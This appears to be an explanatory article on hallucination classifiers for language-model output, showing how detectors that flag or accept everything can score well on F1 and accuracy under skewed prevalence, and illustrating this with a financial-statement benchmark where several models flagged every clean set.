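# Detector Collapse in Hallucination Classifiers: Why Recall Must Be Reported with Accuracy on Clean Inputs

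## What is a hallucination classifier, and when has it collapsed?

A hallucination classifier is a program that reads a text, usually next to a source document, and either accepts it as supported or flags it as unsupported. Researchers also call it a detector or a verifier. Its main use is to check the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually incorrect or has no support in external evidence.

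Any detector will miss some errors and raise some false alarms, but a collapsed detector returns the same verdict for nearly every text. Detector collapse is easy to overlook because a detector that flags every text also flags every text that contains an error.

### What the detectors judge

What counts as "supported" depends on the setting. In a closed-domain setting, there is a source, such as a contract or a set of news articles, and the detector checks only whether the text follows from it. Researchers call this standard faithfulness. In an open-domain setting, there is no source and the standard is factuality, or whether the text is true of the world, so the detector has to find its own evidence or look for signs of model uncertainty. A claim can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model answers a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*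 and adds that the author finished the manuscript in 1797. If the source doesn't mention 1797, a faithfulness detector should flag the addition even if it is true, because a flag means only that the source doesn't support the claim, not that the claim is false.

Detectors also differ in how much text they judge at once. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) splits an answer into self-contained claims and labels each one fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. A claim with even one unsupported part does not count as fully supported. The *HALLMARK* benchmark (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether a detector can tell if a single bibliography entry is real or fabricated. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gives the model a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement together and asks whether anything in them is inconsistent.

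It matters whether a detector is scored on claims or whole documents, because small mistakes add up. Suppose a document contains 20 claims and is flagged if any one of them is flagged. If a detector accepts 95% of clean claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a clean document only 0.95<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about 36%. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematical solutions, uses this kind of strict rule, counting a solution as wrong if any step in it is wrong.

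### How they reach a verdict

Entailment classifiers come from an older task, natural language inference, in which a model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. These models have difficulty with long sources, so each method divides the source in its own way. INFUSE, one of the methods that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, ranks the source's sentences by relevance to the claim and adds the top ones to an evidence set until the probability of "neutral" starts to rise. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores the claim against each chunk.

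Fine-tuned judge models have had extra training specifically to detect hallucinations. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) gives the example of HHEM, Vectara's classifier, which compares a text with its source and returns a yes-or-no label. Patronus Lynx-70B is much larger and returns PASS or FAIL with its reasons. This category overlaps with entailment classifiers. Metropolitansky and Larson classify Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as an entailment model, although it is a fine-tuned language model with seven billion parameters.

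A prompted language model needs no special training. The user gives a general-purpose LLM the source, the text to check and some instructions, and the LLM returns a verdict. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, has an LLM break an answer into statements and reports the fraction that the retrieved context supports. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals* (2026) prompts a small open model, Mistral-7B, to return a verdict of 0 or 1 and a short reason.

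Other detectors compute a score and flag whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Some of these need no source. One such method asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary. *LAAF* (2026) gives an example in which ten answers to a clinical question fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The entropy of that split, a standard measure of disorder, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80, or 0.73 of the maximum for three groups. Whether 0.73 is too high depends on the threshold. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) set its own threshold at 0.44 using development data. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) instead trains simple classifiers on a model's internal activations and flags at a probability of 0.5 or more.

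Applying a threshold is the last step of most detectors rather than a separate kind of detector. Entailment classifiers produce probabilities too, and Metropolitansky and Larson tried five cut-offs on each, from 0.5 to 0.9. In another *LAAF* example, a guideline supports three of an answer's four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 flags the answer, but it would pass at 0.70.

None of these approaches is best in every setting. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of methods on the outputs of one Llama model. Methods based on uncertainty or internal representations outperformed the paper's own keyword-perturbation method on school mathematics. Checks against evidence were highly competitive when a reference text was available.

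### The table of verdicts and truths

Take 50 clean documents, meaning valid ones with no known unsupported content. Copy each of them and insert one known error into the copy. *NumPert* (2025) does this with numbers, altering a figure in a true claim so that the claim becomes false. The result is 50 clean and 50 perturbed documents. Suppose a reasonably good detector reads all hundred:

| | Perturbed | Clean |
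|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Accepted | 10 | 45 |

Recall is the share of perturbed documents that the detector flags, here 40/50 or 80%. Clean-input accuracy, also known as specificity, is the share of clean documents that it accepts, 45/50 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, 5/50 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are perturbed, 40/45 or 89%.

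Now add two detectors that don't read the documents at all.

| Detector | Perturbed flagged | Clean flagged | Recall | Clean-input accuracy | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% | 90% | 10% | 89% |
| Flag-all | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Accept-all | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | undefined |

On recall alone, flag-all beats the useful detector. On clean-input accuracy alone, accept-all does. The 50% precision of flag-all is only the prevalence, the share of documents that contain an error; with 5 bad documents in a hundred it would be 5%. Accept-all has no precision, since it never flags anything. (F1, balanced accuracy and other summary scores mix these cells in various ways, and some of them hide the problem.)

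A quick check is to subtract the false positive rate from recall. The difference is 70 points for the useful detector and zero for the other two, because a detector whose verdicts do not depend on a document's contents flags the same share of hallucinated and clean documents.

Real detectors sometimes decline to answer, so the table needs either a third row for abstentions or a rule for handling them. The choice of rule can change recall a lot. Kim and colleagues built a rule-based citation checker that reaches 82.0% recall when its abstentions count as acceptances. Excluding abstentions raises recall to 99.2% on the 86% of entries that the checker decides, and the false positive rate hardly changes. A middle label can also hide a model's bias toward one verdict. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the model Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence"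 for 289 of 858 scientific claims whose correct label was "Support". Those 289 answers are false alarms only if "Not Enough Evidence" counts as a flag.

### The same table under two conventions

So far a flag has been the positive verdict, as in a medical test, where "positive" means that the test found something. Kim and colleagues use this convention. Many papers on verification do the opposite and make "valid" or "correct" the positive class. Nothing about the detector changes, but the names of the rates swap places. For the useful detector above:

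| Rate | Flag is positive | "Valid" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 45/50 = 90% |
| True negative rate | 45/50 = 90% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Precision | 40/45 = 89% | 45/55 = 82% |

When "valid" is the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of valid documents that the detector accepts, which is usually called specificity. The choice of positive class therefore determines which collapsed detector has a true positive rate of 100%, with flag-all reaching it in the left column and accept-all in the right.

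Pandit and colleagues follow the right-hand convention, so the weak verifiers they report as having a true positive rate close to 1 are ones that accept nearly every answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers that grade answers during LLM training, also counts an accepted wrong answer as a false positive. It lists one such grader, AceMath-7B-RM, with a false positive rate of 2.0%, meaning that it accepts 2.0% of wrong answers. The grader also rejects 39.2% of correct answers. With flags as positives, its recall is 98.0% and its false positive rate is 39.2%, so a reader used to that convention would misread the listed 2.0% as a very low rate of false alarms.

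Raw labels can cause the same confusion. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals* codes a hallucination as 1, while *HIVE* (2026), from the same month, codes it as 0. Metropolitansky and Larson avoid this problem by reporting recall separately for supported and unsupported claims and including the class in each metric's name.

### What counts as collapse

A detector has collapsed on a given kind of input when it gives nearly all inputs the same verdict, whether or not they contain an error. If it flags nearly everything, recall is close to 100% and clean-input accuracy is close to zero. If it accepts nearly everything, recall is close to zero and clean-input accuracy is close to 100%. Both numbers are necessary because a high flag rate alone doesn't show collapse. On a test set of 95 documents with errors and 5 clean ones, a perfect detector flags 95% of the documents.

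There is no agreed threshold for "nearly all". Panda classes models that flagged 95–100% of error-free statements as "severely biased" and puts one that flagged 83.7% in a milder class, which seems a sensible place to draw the line.

INFUSE collapsed on one set of claims but not on another, so a report that it collapsed needs to specify the claims it was tested on. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran it on claims from LLM answers about news stories, it flagged every unsupported claim but accepted only 0.3% of the supported ones. On claims from book summaries, it flagged 82.3% of the unsupported claims and accepted 36.8% of the supported ones, which is poor but not a collapse.

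The definition also depends only on the verdicts, whatever caused them. *HIVE* labels an example "hallucinated" by default if the software can't read the judge model's reply. A judge with consistently broken formatting would therefore produce the same verdicts as a flag-all detector, even though none of them came from its own assessment of the examples.

A strong lean differs from collapse because the detector can still partly tell faulty inputs from clean ones. The model most prone to flagging in *HALLMARK*, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged 91.1% of the fabricated or faulty citations and 70.2% of the valid ones. At those rates, it would flag 46 of the 50 perturbed documents and 35 of the 50 clean ones in the example above. Its flags would tell us little, but 15 of the 19 documents it accepted would be clean, so its acceptances would be informative, whereas a detector that flags everything never accepts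 a document. Detectors can also lean toward accepting. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, GPT-4.1 Mini, given whole books as the source, accepted 98.7% of supported claims and caught 17.7% of unsupported ones.

Random guessing also scores zero on the subtraction test, but its verdicts vary, whereas a collapsed detector gives nearly the same verdict every time. Pandit and colleagues define a guesser as a verifier that is right half the time on correct inputs and half the time on incorrect ones. On the hundred documents, it would flag about 25 in each column, because its verdicts don't depend on whether a document is correct. A detector that flags 97% of documents at random would count as collapsed, and in practice it would differ little from one that flags everything.

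In the last case, the score is good but the threshold is bad. Suppose the clean documents all get support scores between 0.70 and 0.80 and the perturbed ones between 0.40 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.85 flags all hundred documents, and lowering it to 0.65 removes every mistake. The verdicts at 0.85 have collapsed, but the score separates the two groups perfectly, so only the threshold needs to change. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations* (2026) describes a common way to choose it: set some test samples aside, compute recall and the false positive rate at every threshold, and pick the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false positive rate under a fixed cap.

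Researchers use the AUROC to tell whether a different threshold could fix a detector. It is the probability that the detector's score ranks a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one. Random ranking gets 0.5, and the imaginary score above gets 1. INFUSE got 0.58 on a subset of the news claims. A lower threshold would have let more claims through, but it could not have made INFUSE a good detector.

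A prompted LLM that answers only yes or no produces no score whose threshold can be adjusted, so researchers have to construct one. Metropolitansky and Larson asked for three verdicts per claim and used the share that were "fully supported" as the score, which can take only four values. *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a prompt for the model to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

"Detector collapse" is not an established name for these failures. Kim and colleagues write that precision "collapses at realistic prevalence", but they mean that flags become unreliable when errors are rare, which can happen even to a detector that discriminates well. Panda calls flagging everything "always-error" behaviour and the wider tendency "error-detection bias". *Checking the Checkers* describes the opposite tendency, in which judges "over-accept", and Pandit and colleagues call current verifiers "too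 generous". *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) places models on a range from strict to permissive.

The most common term is probably "over-flagging", which is also the most loosely used. Kim and colleagues apply it to false positive rates of 41% and above, though 41% is far short of collapse. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, says that Lynx-70B "over-flags" on the basis of its precision, which was between 0.36 and 0.57, and uses a second model to re-read everything that Lynx fails. Clean-input accuracy is needed to tell whether precision in that range comes from a detector with a moderate bias toward flagging or from one that flags everything in a set where about half the answers are bad.

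## Why can a detector that flags everything score well?

The scores that papers usually report for a detector depend on the test set as well as the detector. If most test inputs contain an error, a detector that flags everything is right most of the time, and the same is true of a detector that accepts everything when few inputs contain an error.

### The scores as functions of prevalence

If *p* is the prevalence, flag-all has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*. It is correct only on the faulty inputs, so its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also *p*. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for flag-all is 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

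An accept-all detector has a recall of 0 and an accuracy of 1 − *p*. Its precision is undefined, but its F1 is 0. This is because F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, and TP is 0 for this detector.

The table shows these values at three prevalences, alongside those for the useful detector from the earlier example, which flags 80% of faulty documents and accepts 90% of clean ones.

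| Prevalence | Detector | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Flag-all | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 5% | Accept-all | 0.00 | undefined | 0.950 | 0.000 |
| 5% | Useful | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.895 | 0.432 |
| 50% | Flag-all | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 50% | Accept-all | 0.00 | undefined | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 50% | Useful | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| 95% | Flag-all | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
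| 95% | Accept-all | 0.00 | undefined | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 95% | Useful | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.805 | 0.886 |

At 95% prevalence, flag-all beats the useful detector on recall, accuracy and F1. At 5%, accept-all beats it on accuracy. The useful detector behaves identically in all three blocks, yet its F1 doubles between the first and the last. (Its precision at 5% is a practical problem too, because errors are often rare in real use.)

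A little algebra gives the crossover point. Write *R* for recall and *C* for clean-input accuracy. A detector has a higher F1 than flag-all only if

1 − *R* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

A detector beats flag-all on F1 only if the share of errors it misses is smaller than the share of all inputs that are clean and accepted. The useful detector fails this condition once prevalence passes 78%. Since *C* cannot exceed 1, a detector whose recall is below the prevalence always has a lower F1 than flag-all, even if it never raises a false alarm.

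Accept-all gets the same advantage when "valid" is the positive class. Its F1 is then 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), or 0.974 at 5% prevalence, although the same verdicts have an F1 of 0 in the table. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against choosing an LLM judge by accuracy, precision or F1 because these scores are sensitive to class imbalance and to an arbitrary choice of positive class.

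### Lopsided test sets

Prevalences of 5% and 95% are realistic. Human annotators marked the hallucinations in RAGTruth, a set of 17,790 responses from six language models to 2,965 prompts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the hallucination rate for each model and task. In the data-to-text task, the model writes an overview of a business from structured data.

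| Responses | Hallucination rate | Flag-all accuracy | Flag-all F1 | Accept-all accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, data-to-text | 95.16% | 95.16% | 0.975 | 4.84% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, question answering | 40.34% | 40.34% | 0.575 | 59.66% |
| GPT-4, data-to-text | 28.07% | 28.07% | 0.438 | 71.93% |
| GPT-4, question answering | 4.25% | 4.25% | 0.082 | 95.75% |

These models date from 2023, so their rates can't be used to estimate those of current models, but the same arithmetic applies. A paper could report 95% accuracy for flag-all by testing only on the first row, or nearly 96% for accept-all by testing only on the last.

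Recent datasets can be just as lopsided. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), 96% of the training examples in PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset, contain hallucinations. A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.98 on them. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports F1 values above 0.94 for many detectors on answers from one model, OLMoE, and warns that extreme label imbalance has probably inflated them. A detector that flags everything would reach 0.94 if 89% of the answers were hallucinated.

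Detectors that label individual tokens usually face the opposite imbalance. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), about 4% of tokens were positive. Classifiers without a final sequence-labelling layer had accuracies between 0.95 and 0.96 and an average F1 of 0.03. A detector that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 0.96, so those accuracies don't show that the classifiers learned anything.

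The simplest protection is to report the constant detectors' scores on the same data. *HalluScan* (2026) does this, listing an always-positive detector, a majority-class detector and a random one as baselines. If a paper omits these scores, a reader can often calculate them from the prevalence, *p*. Accuracy is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*C*, so if a paper gives accuracy, recall (*R*) and clean-input accuracy (*C*), then *p* = (accuracy − *C*)/(*R* − *C*).

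*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three. It tests four detectors on sentences from machine-written biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. Two entailment classifiers tied for the best F1, at 0.734. The reported figures imply that about 62% of the sentences contained hallucinations. At that prevalence, flag-all has an F1 of 0.77, higher than all four detectors. One of the two entailment classifiers flagged 82% of the hallucinated sentences but accepted only 33% of the factual ones. On a second benchmark, where about 42% of the texts were hallucinated, flag-all would score 0.60, and the two detectors tested scored 0.642 and 0.568. The paper reports specificity beside F1, which makes the weakness visible, and comments on the low specificity of the entailment classifiers. F1 rankings of models that check financial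 statements have the same problem.

The same paper contains a complete row of results for a detector that flags everything. The detector is a baseline built on the language model RoBERTa-large, and the test is to identify machine-written text, so a flag means "a machine wrote this". GPT-5.4 wrote the machine-written half of the test set.

| Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | ROC area |
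|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.231 |

Every figure except the ROC area matches the flag-all row at 50% prevalence. On its own, an F1 of 0.667 would suggest a mediocre detector. Averaging the columns doesn't help much either, since the table's summary column, the mean of seven scores, gives this detector 0.465.

### Scores that give a constant verdict no credit

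Several scores correct for prevalence. One is Youden's J, the quick check described earlier, which is recall minus the false positive rate, or equivalently recall plus clean-input accuracy minus 1. A detector that flags inputs at random with probability *q* has a recall and a false positive rate of *q*, so its J is 0. This includes detectors that flag everything (*q* = 1) or accept everything (*q* = 0). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and clean-input accuracy, or (1 + J)/2, so all of these detectors score 0.5 at any prevalence.

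Collot and colleagues recommend J, or equivalently balanced accuracy, for choosing a judge that will compare how often different models misbehave. A detector's overall flag rate is its false positive rate plus J × *p*, where *p* is the hallucination rate, so the gap between two models' flag rates is J times the true gap. Suppose one model hallucinates in 20% of its answers and another in 30%. The useful detector, with a J of 0.7, flags 24% and 31%, which shrinks the gap from ten points to seven but preserves the order. A detector that flags everything would flag 100% for both. This argument assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same for both models' answers, which isn't guaranteed.

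The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. With TP for correct flags, TN for correct acceptances, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and averages 0 for random flagging. If a detector gives the same verdict to every document, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is usually recorded as 0. On the earlier set of 50 perturbed and 50 clean documents, the useful detector's MCC is 0.70. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in peer reviews, reports MCC alongside F1 because MCC uses all four cells of the table.

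MCC still changes with prevalence. The useful detector's MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.45 when 5% of the documents are faulty and to 0.36 when 95% are. A single document can also change MCC substantially. If a flag-all detector accepted one of the 50 clean documents, its J would rise from 0 to 0.02, but its MCC would rise to 0.10.

Pandit and colleagues use balanced accuracy together with a stricter score, balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two class accuracies, 2*RC*/(*R* + *C*). Balanced F1 is the same whichever class is treated as positive, and it is 0 if either accuracy is 0. A detector that gives every input the same verdict therefore scores 0 at any prevalence. (Its pair accuracy is also 0, because it gets one member of every clean and perturbed pair wrong.) In their test of whether verifiers could judge single steps of a mathematical solution, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy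 of 54.28% and a balanced F1 of 18.37%. Only one pair of class accuracies fits both numbers, about 98% and 10%. Pandit and colleagues also found that weak verifiers accepted almost every step, so the 98% must be the accuracy on correct steps.

The drawback of balanced F1 is that random guessing scores well. A detector that flags at random with probability *q* has a balanced F1 of 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 for a fair coin. The coin therefore scores far higher than Llama-3.3-70B, even though Llama's verdicts, unlike the coin's, contained a little information. A low balanced F1 is good evidence of a lopsided detector, but a detector with no skill can still get a middling score.

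The name "F1" can also mislead, because papers use it for different scores. ProcessBench, an older benchmark of mathematical reasoning, uses it for the same harmonic mean. Other papers report macro F1, the average of two ordinary F1 scores, one with each class as the positive one. For flag-all, the clean class contributes 0, so macro F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*) and cannot exceed 0.5. Dubanowska and colleagues list several detectors with a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.4505. With that recall and precision, the F1 of the flagged class would be 0.901, so the reported figure must be the macro average. ProcessBench's version would be 0 for the same verdicts.

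### Good ranking, collapsed threshold

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also gives no credit for a constant verdict, but it measures the detector's scores before a threshold is applied. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Both rates are 0 when the detector accepts everything and 1 when it flags everything, so every ROC curve runs between those two points. The area under the curve is the same whichever threshold the detector uses.

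Dubanowska and colleagues trained SAPLMA, a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on RAGTruth's question-answering task and tested it on data-to-text. Its AUROC was 0.593, modestly better than chance, but its recall was 1.000 and its precision equalled the prevalence, which means it flagged every response.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) report a wider gap in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. They broke generated text into small question-and-answer pairs, had models judge whether a reference text supported each one, and accepted pairs that scored at least 0.5. On answers from generative search engines, two entailment models ranked the pairs almost equally well, with AUROCs of 80.5% for TrueTeacher and 83.4% for MiniCheck. At the 0.5 threshold, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 76.3%, while TrueTeacher's was 57.8%, not far above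 the 50% a detector gets by giving every pair the same verdict.

TrueTeacher's threshold was a poor one for this data. If no threshold gave a J above some value *j*, the area under the curve could be at most 1 − (1 − *j*)²/2. An area of 0.805 requires *j* to be at least 0.375, so at least one threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of 69% or better. Finding such a threshold takes labelled examples from the same kind of text. Cattan and colleagues could have used their development set for this, but they followed common practice and kept one threshold for every dataset. They could not compute an AUROC for GPT-4o because it didn't provide probabilities for its answers.

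A badly chosen tuning target can cause the collapse. If the threshold is chosen to maximise F1 and the score ranks no better than chance, recall never exceeds the false positive rate. No threshold can then satisfy the inequality for beating flag-all, so tuning selects flag-all. This may have happened to the RoBERTa baseline. Its ROC area of 0.231 means that it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than GPT-5.4's text, so flagging everything probably gave the highest F1. Reversing the score would have raised the area to 0.769.

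Other rows in Zhang and colleagues' table fit the same explanation. DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered versions, accepted 90.7% of human texts when the machine text came from GPT-5.4 and 0.1% when it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human answers come from the same corpus both times, so the threshold must have moved. A simpler baseline, which scores a text by its likelihood under a language model, had a decent ROC area of 0.698 on the Gemini 3.1 Pro set but accepted only 1.5% of the human texts. Its F1 was 0.669, barely above the 0.667 from flagging everything.

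When errors are rare, AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector will be in practice. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the tokens at which hallucinations begin, about 2.4% of the total. Two detectors had AUROCs of 0.895 and 0.900, but the areas under their precision-recall curves were 0.362 and 0.330. Random scores would get 0.024, so both detectors had found a real signal, but a much less usable one than an AUROC of 0.90 suggests. The precision-recall area depends on prevalence, however, and random scores get an area equal to *p*, so at 95% prevalence they would get 0.95. Like AUROC, this area covers all thresholds, so it cannot show that a detector has collapsed at the one in use.

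### What a single number leaves out

Even scores that correct for prevalence can be similar for detectors that fail in opposite ways. For example, in Metropolitansky and Larson's book-summary test, INFUSE, the entailment method, flagged too much, while GPT-4.1 Mini accepted too much. The last three rows of the table are derived from the published figures.

| | INFUSE | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
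| Recall | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Clean-input accuracy | 36.8% | 98.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Macro F1 | 40.5% | 60.7% |
| Youden's J | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Balanced F1 | 51% | 30% |
| MCC | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The two detectors score almost the same on balanced accuracy and J. INFUSE scores higher on balanced F1, while GPT-4.1 Mini scores higher on macro F1 and MCC. The rankings differ because only about 14% of the claims were unsupported. Macro F1 and MCC take account of the precision of the flags, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rare flags were right 68% of the time, against 17% for INFUSE. No formula can settle which detector is better, because that depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm. A user can decide from the first two rows, which can't be reconstructed from any one of the other five.

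When a table reports many metrics, a collapsed detector can even rank first on some of them. On the news claims, INFUSE flagged nearly everything and had the highest recall for unsupported claims of any method, 100%. It also had the highest precision for supported claims, again 100%, but that figure rests on a single claim. INFUSE accepted 0.3% of the supported claims in a set of 560, which can only be one.

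Pooling different tasks can also hide a detector's failure within each task. Dubanowska and colleagues built a deliberately naive classifier for RAGTruth that flags every data-to-text response and accepts everything else, so its verdict never varies within a task. On the pooled responses from LLaMA-2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.712 and a correlation with the true labels of 0.449. ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector based on the model's internal workings, scored 0.733 and 0.398. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals balanced accuracy and the correlation is the MCC, so the naive rule gets a balanced accuracy of 71% and a J of 0.42 while ignoring what the responses say. Pooling therefore makes all the corrected scores misleading, along with the two underlying rates. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each task, which would expose the rule.

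Many papers still omit clean-input accuracy. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), for instance, scores detection by precision, recall and F1, with hallucination as the positive class. A reader who also knows the prevalence in the test set can recover the missing rate:

false positive rate = recall × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision]

On LLaMA-2 13B's data-to-text responses, ReDeEP had a precision of 0.936, a recall of 0.949 and an F1 of 0.942, but it probably also flagged most of the clean responses. The hallucination rate for the whole dataset is 95.16%, but the rate in the test portion must be different, because 95.16% would imply a false positive rate above 100%. The paper's other figures suggest a test portion of 150 responses per task, and 138 hallucinated responses out of 150 would fit both the precision and the recall. If those counts are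 right, ReDeEP flagged 131 of the 138 hallucinated responses and 9 of the 12 clean ones, which gives a clean-input accuracy of 25% and an MCC of 0.22. Flagging every response would have given a higher F1 of 0.958.

That 25% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 responses. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%. A test set of almost entirely errors inflates F1 and leaves too few clean inputs to measure false alarms reliably. The two rates are therefore most informative when the paper reports the number of inputs behind each.

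## What happened when language models checked financial statements without errors?

In May 2026, Panda published *FinVerBench*, which tests whether a language model can tell consistent company accounts from accounts with one wrong number. Fourteen models completed the test, which included 43 sets of accounts with no inserted error. Seven models flagged all 43, and two more flagged 41.

### How Panda built the test

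The accounts come from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies tag the figures in these filings so that software can read them. Panda started with 50 companies from the S&P 500 and dropped seven whose reports had a non-standard structure. For each of the other 43, a program used a standard set of tags to build a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, with the previous year's figures included. These statements look like ordinary accounts but have far fewer lines, and the missing lines caused most of the false alarms.

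The program then made up to 46 faulty copies of each set, each with exactly one wrong number. Most of the changes raised or lowered the original figure, at random, by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Some broke a sum within one statement. Others made two statements inconsistent, for example on net income, or broke the link between this year's figures and last year's. The rest altered any visible figure.

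The full collection has 1,942 sets of financial statements with errors and 43 without, so a detector that flagged every set would be right 97.8% of the time and have an F1 of 98.9%. Panda also wrote a rule-based checker, which raised no false alarms on this collection but had an F1 of 69.1%.

To test the language models, Panda drew a smaller sample with all 43 clean sets and 65 faulty ones. In three of the faulty sets, the wrong number was in a line that the formatted accounts didn't show. Nobody could find these errors by reading the accounts, but a detector that flags everything would still get credit for them. Panda removed those three sets, along with 116 similar cases in the full collection. The sample then had 43 clean sets and 62 faulty ones, so 59% were faulty.

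Every model received the same instructions to act as an expert auditor, work through five steps of sums and comparisons, and not flag small rounding differences. It then had to return a yes-or-no verdict, the location of any error and an explanation.

### The results

The table lists the systems in order of F1. The counts and the balanced accuracy follow from the percentages that Panda reports.

| System | Faulty sets flagged (of 62) | Clean sets accepted (of 43) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
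|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 43 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 11 | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 2 | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 2 | 74.4% | 51.5% |
| Seven models that flagged everything | 62 | 0 | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 7 | 71.1% | 51.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 32 | 43 | 68.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 21 | 65.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 34 | 60.8% | 64.5% |

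The seven models in the fifth row, which include the newest in the test, are MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and three GPT-5 models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5). Both Claude models came out later than the Claude model that made no mistakes, so a good result for one version doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. DeepSeek V3.2, which only leaned toward flagging in *HALLMARK*, accepted none of the error-free statements here.

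A test made up only of faulty accounts would have shown none of this. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both flagged all 62 faulty sets, as did the seven models that flagged every set, so the nine would have tied for first place with perfect recall. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave different verdicts on 41 of the 105 sets, all of them clean, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right about all 41.

### Why F1 gets the order wrong

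Flagging everything scores a higher F1 than Llama 4 Scout, the rule-based checker, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. But there seems to be little reason to prefer it to the rule-based checker, which found about half of the errors and never raised a false alarm. Gemma also found half of the errors and accepted 34 of the 43 clean sets.

Neither model could have won on F1, because both had recall close to 50%, below the prevalence of 59%. Even with no false alarms, Gemma's F1 would have been only 66.7%.

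Plain accuracy has a similar problem. Llama 4 Maverick classified 62 of the 105 sets correctly, 41 faulty and 21 clean. A detector that flags every set would also get 62 right, so both have an accuracy of 59.0%.

The rule-based checker ranks second on balanced accuracy, and Gemma ranks third. A detector that flags everything ranks last, at 50%. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, because Gemma's score has a standard error of about four points and Qwen is only five points behind. But Gemma's lead of more than 14 points over the detector that flags everything is too large to be due to chance.

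The rule-based checker came second, but Panda chose the rules because they hold exactly in the clean accounts, so the checker could not raise false alarms on them. It could be less accurate on other companies' clean accounts.

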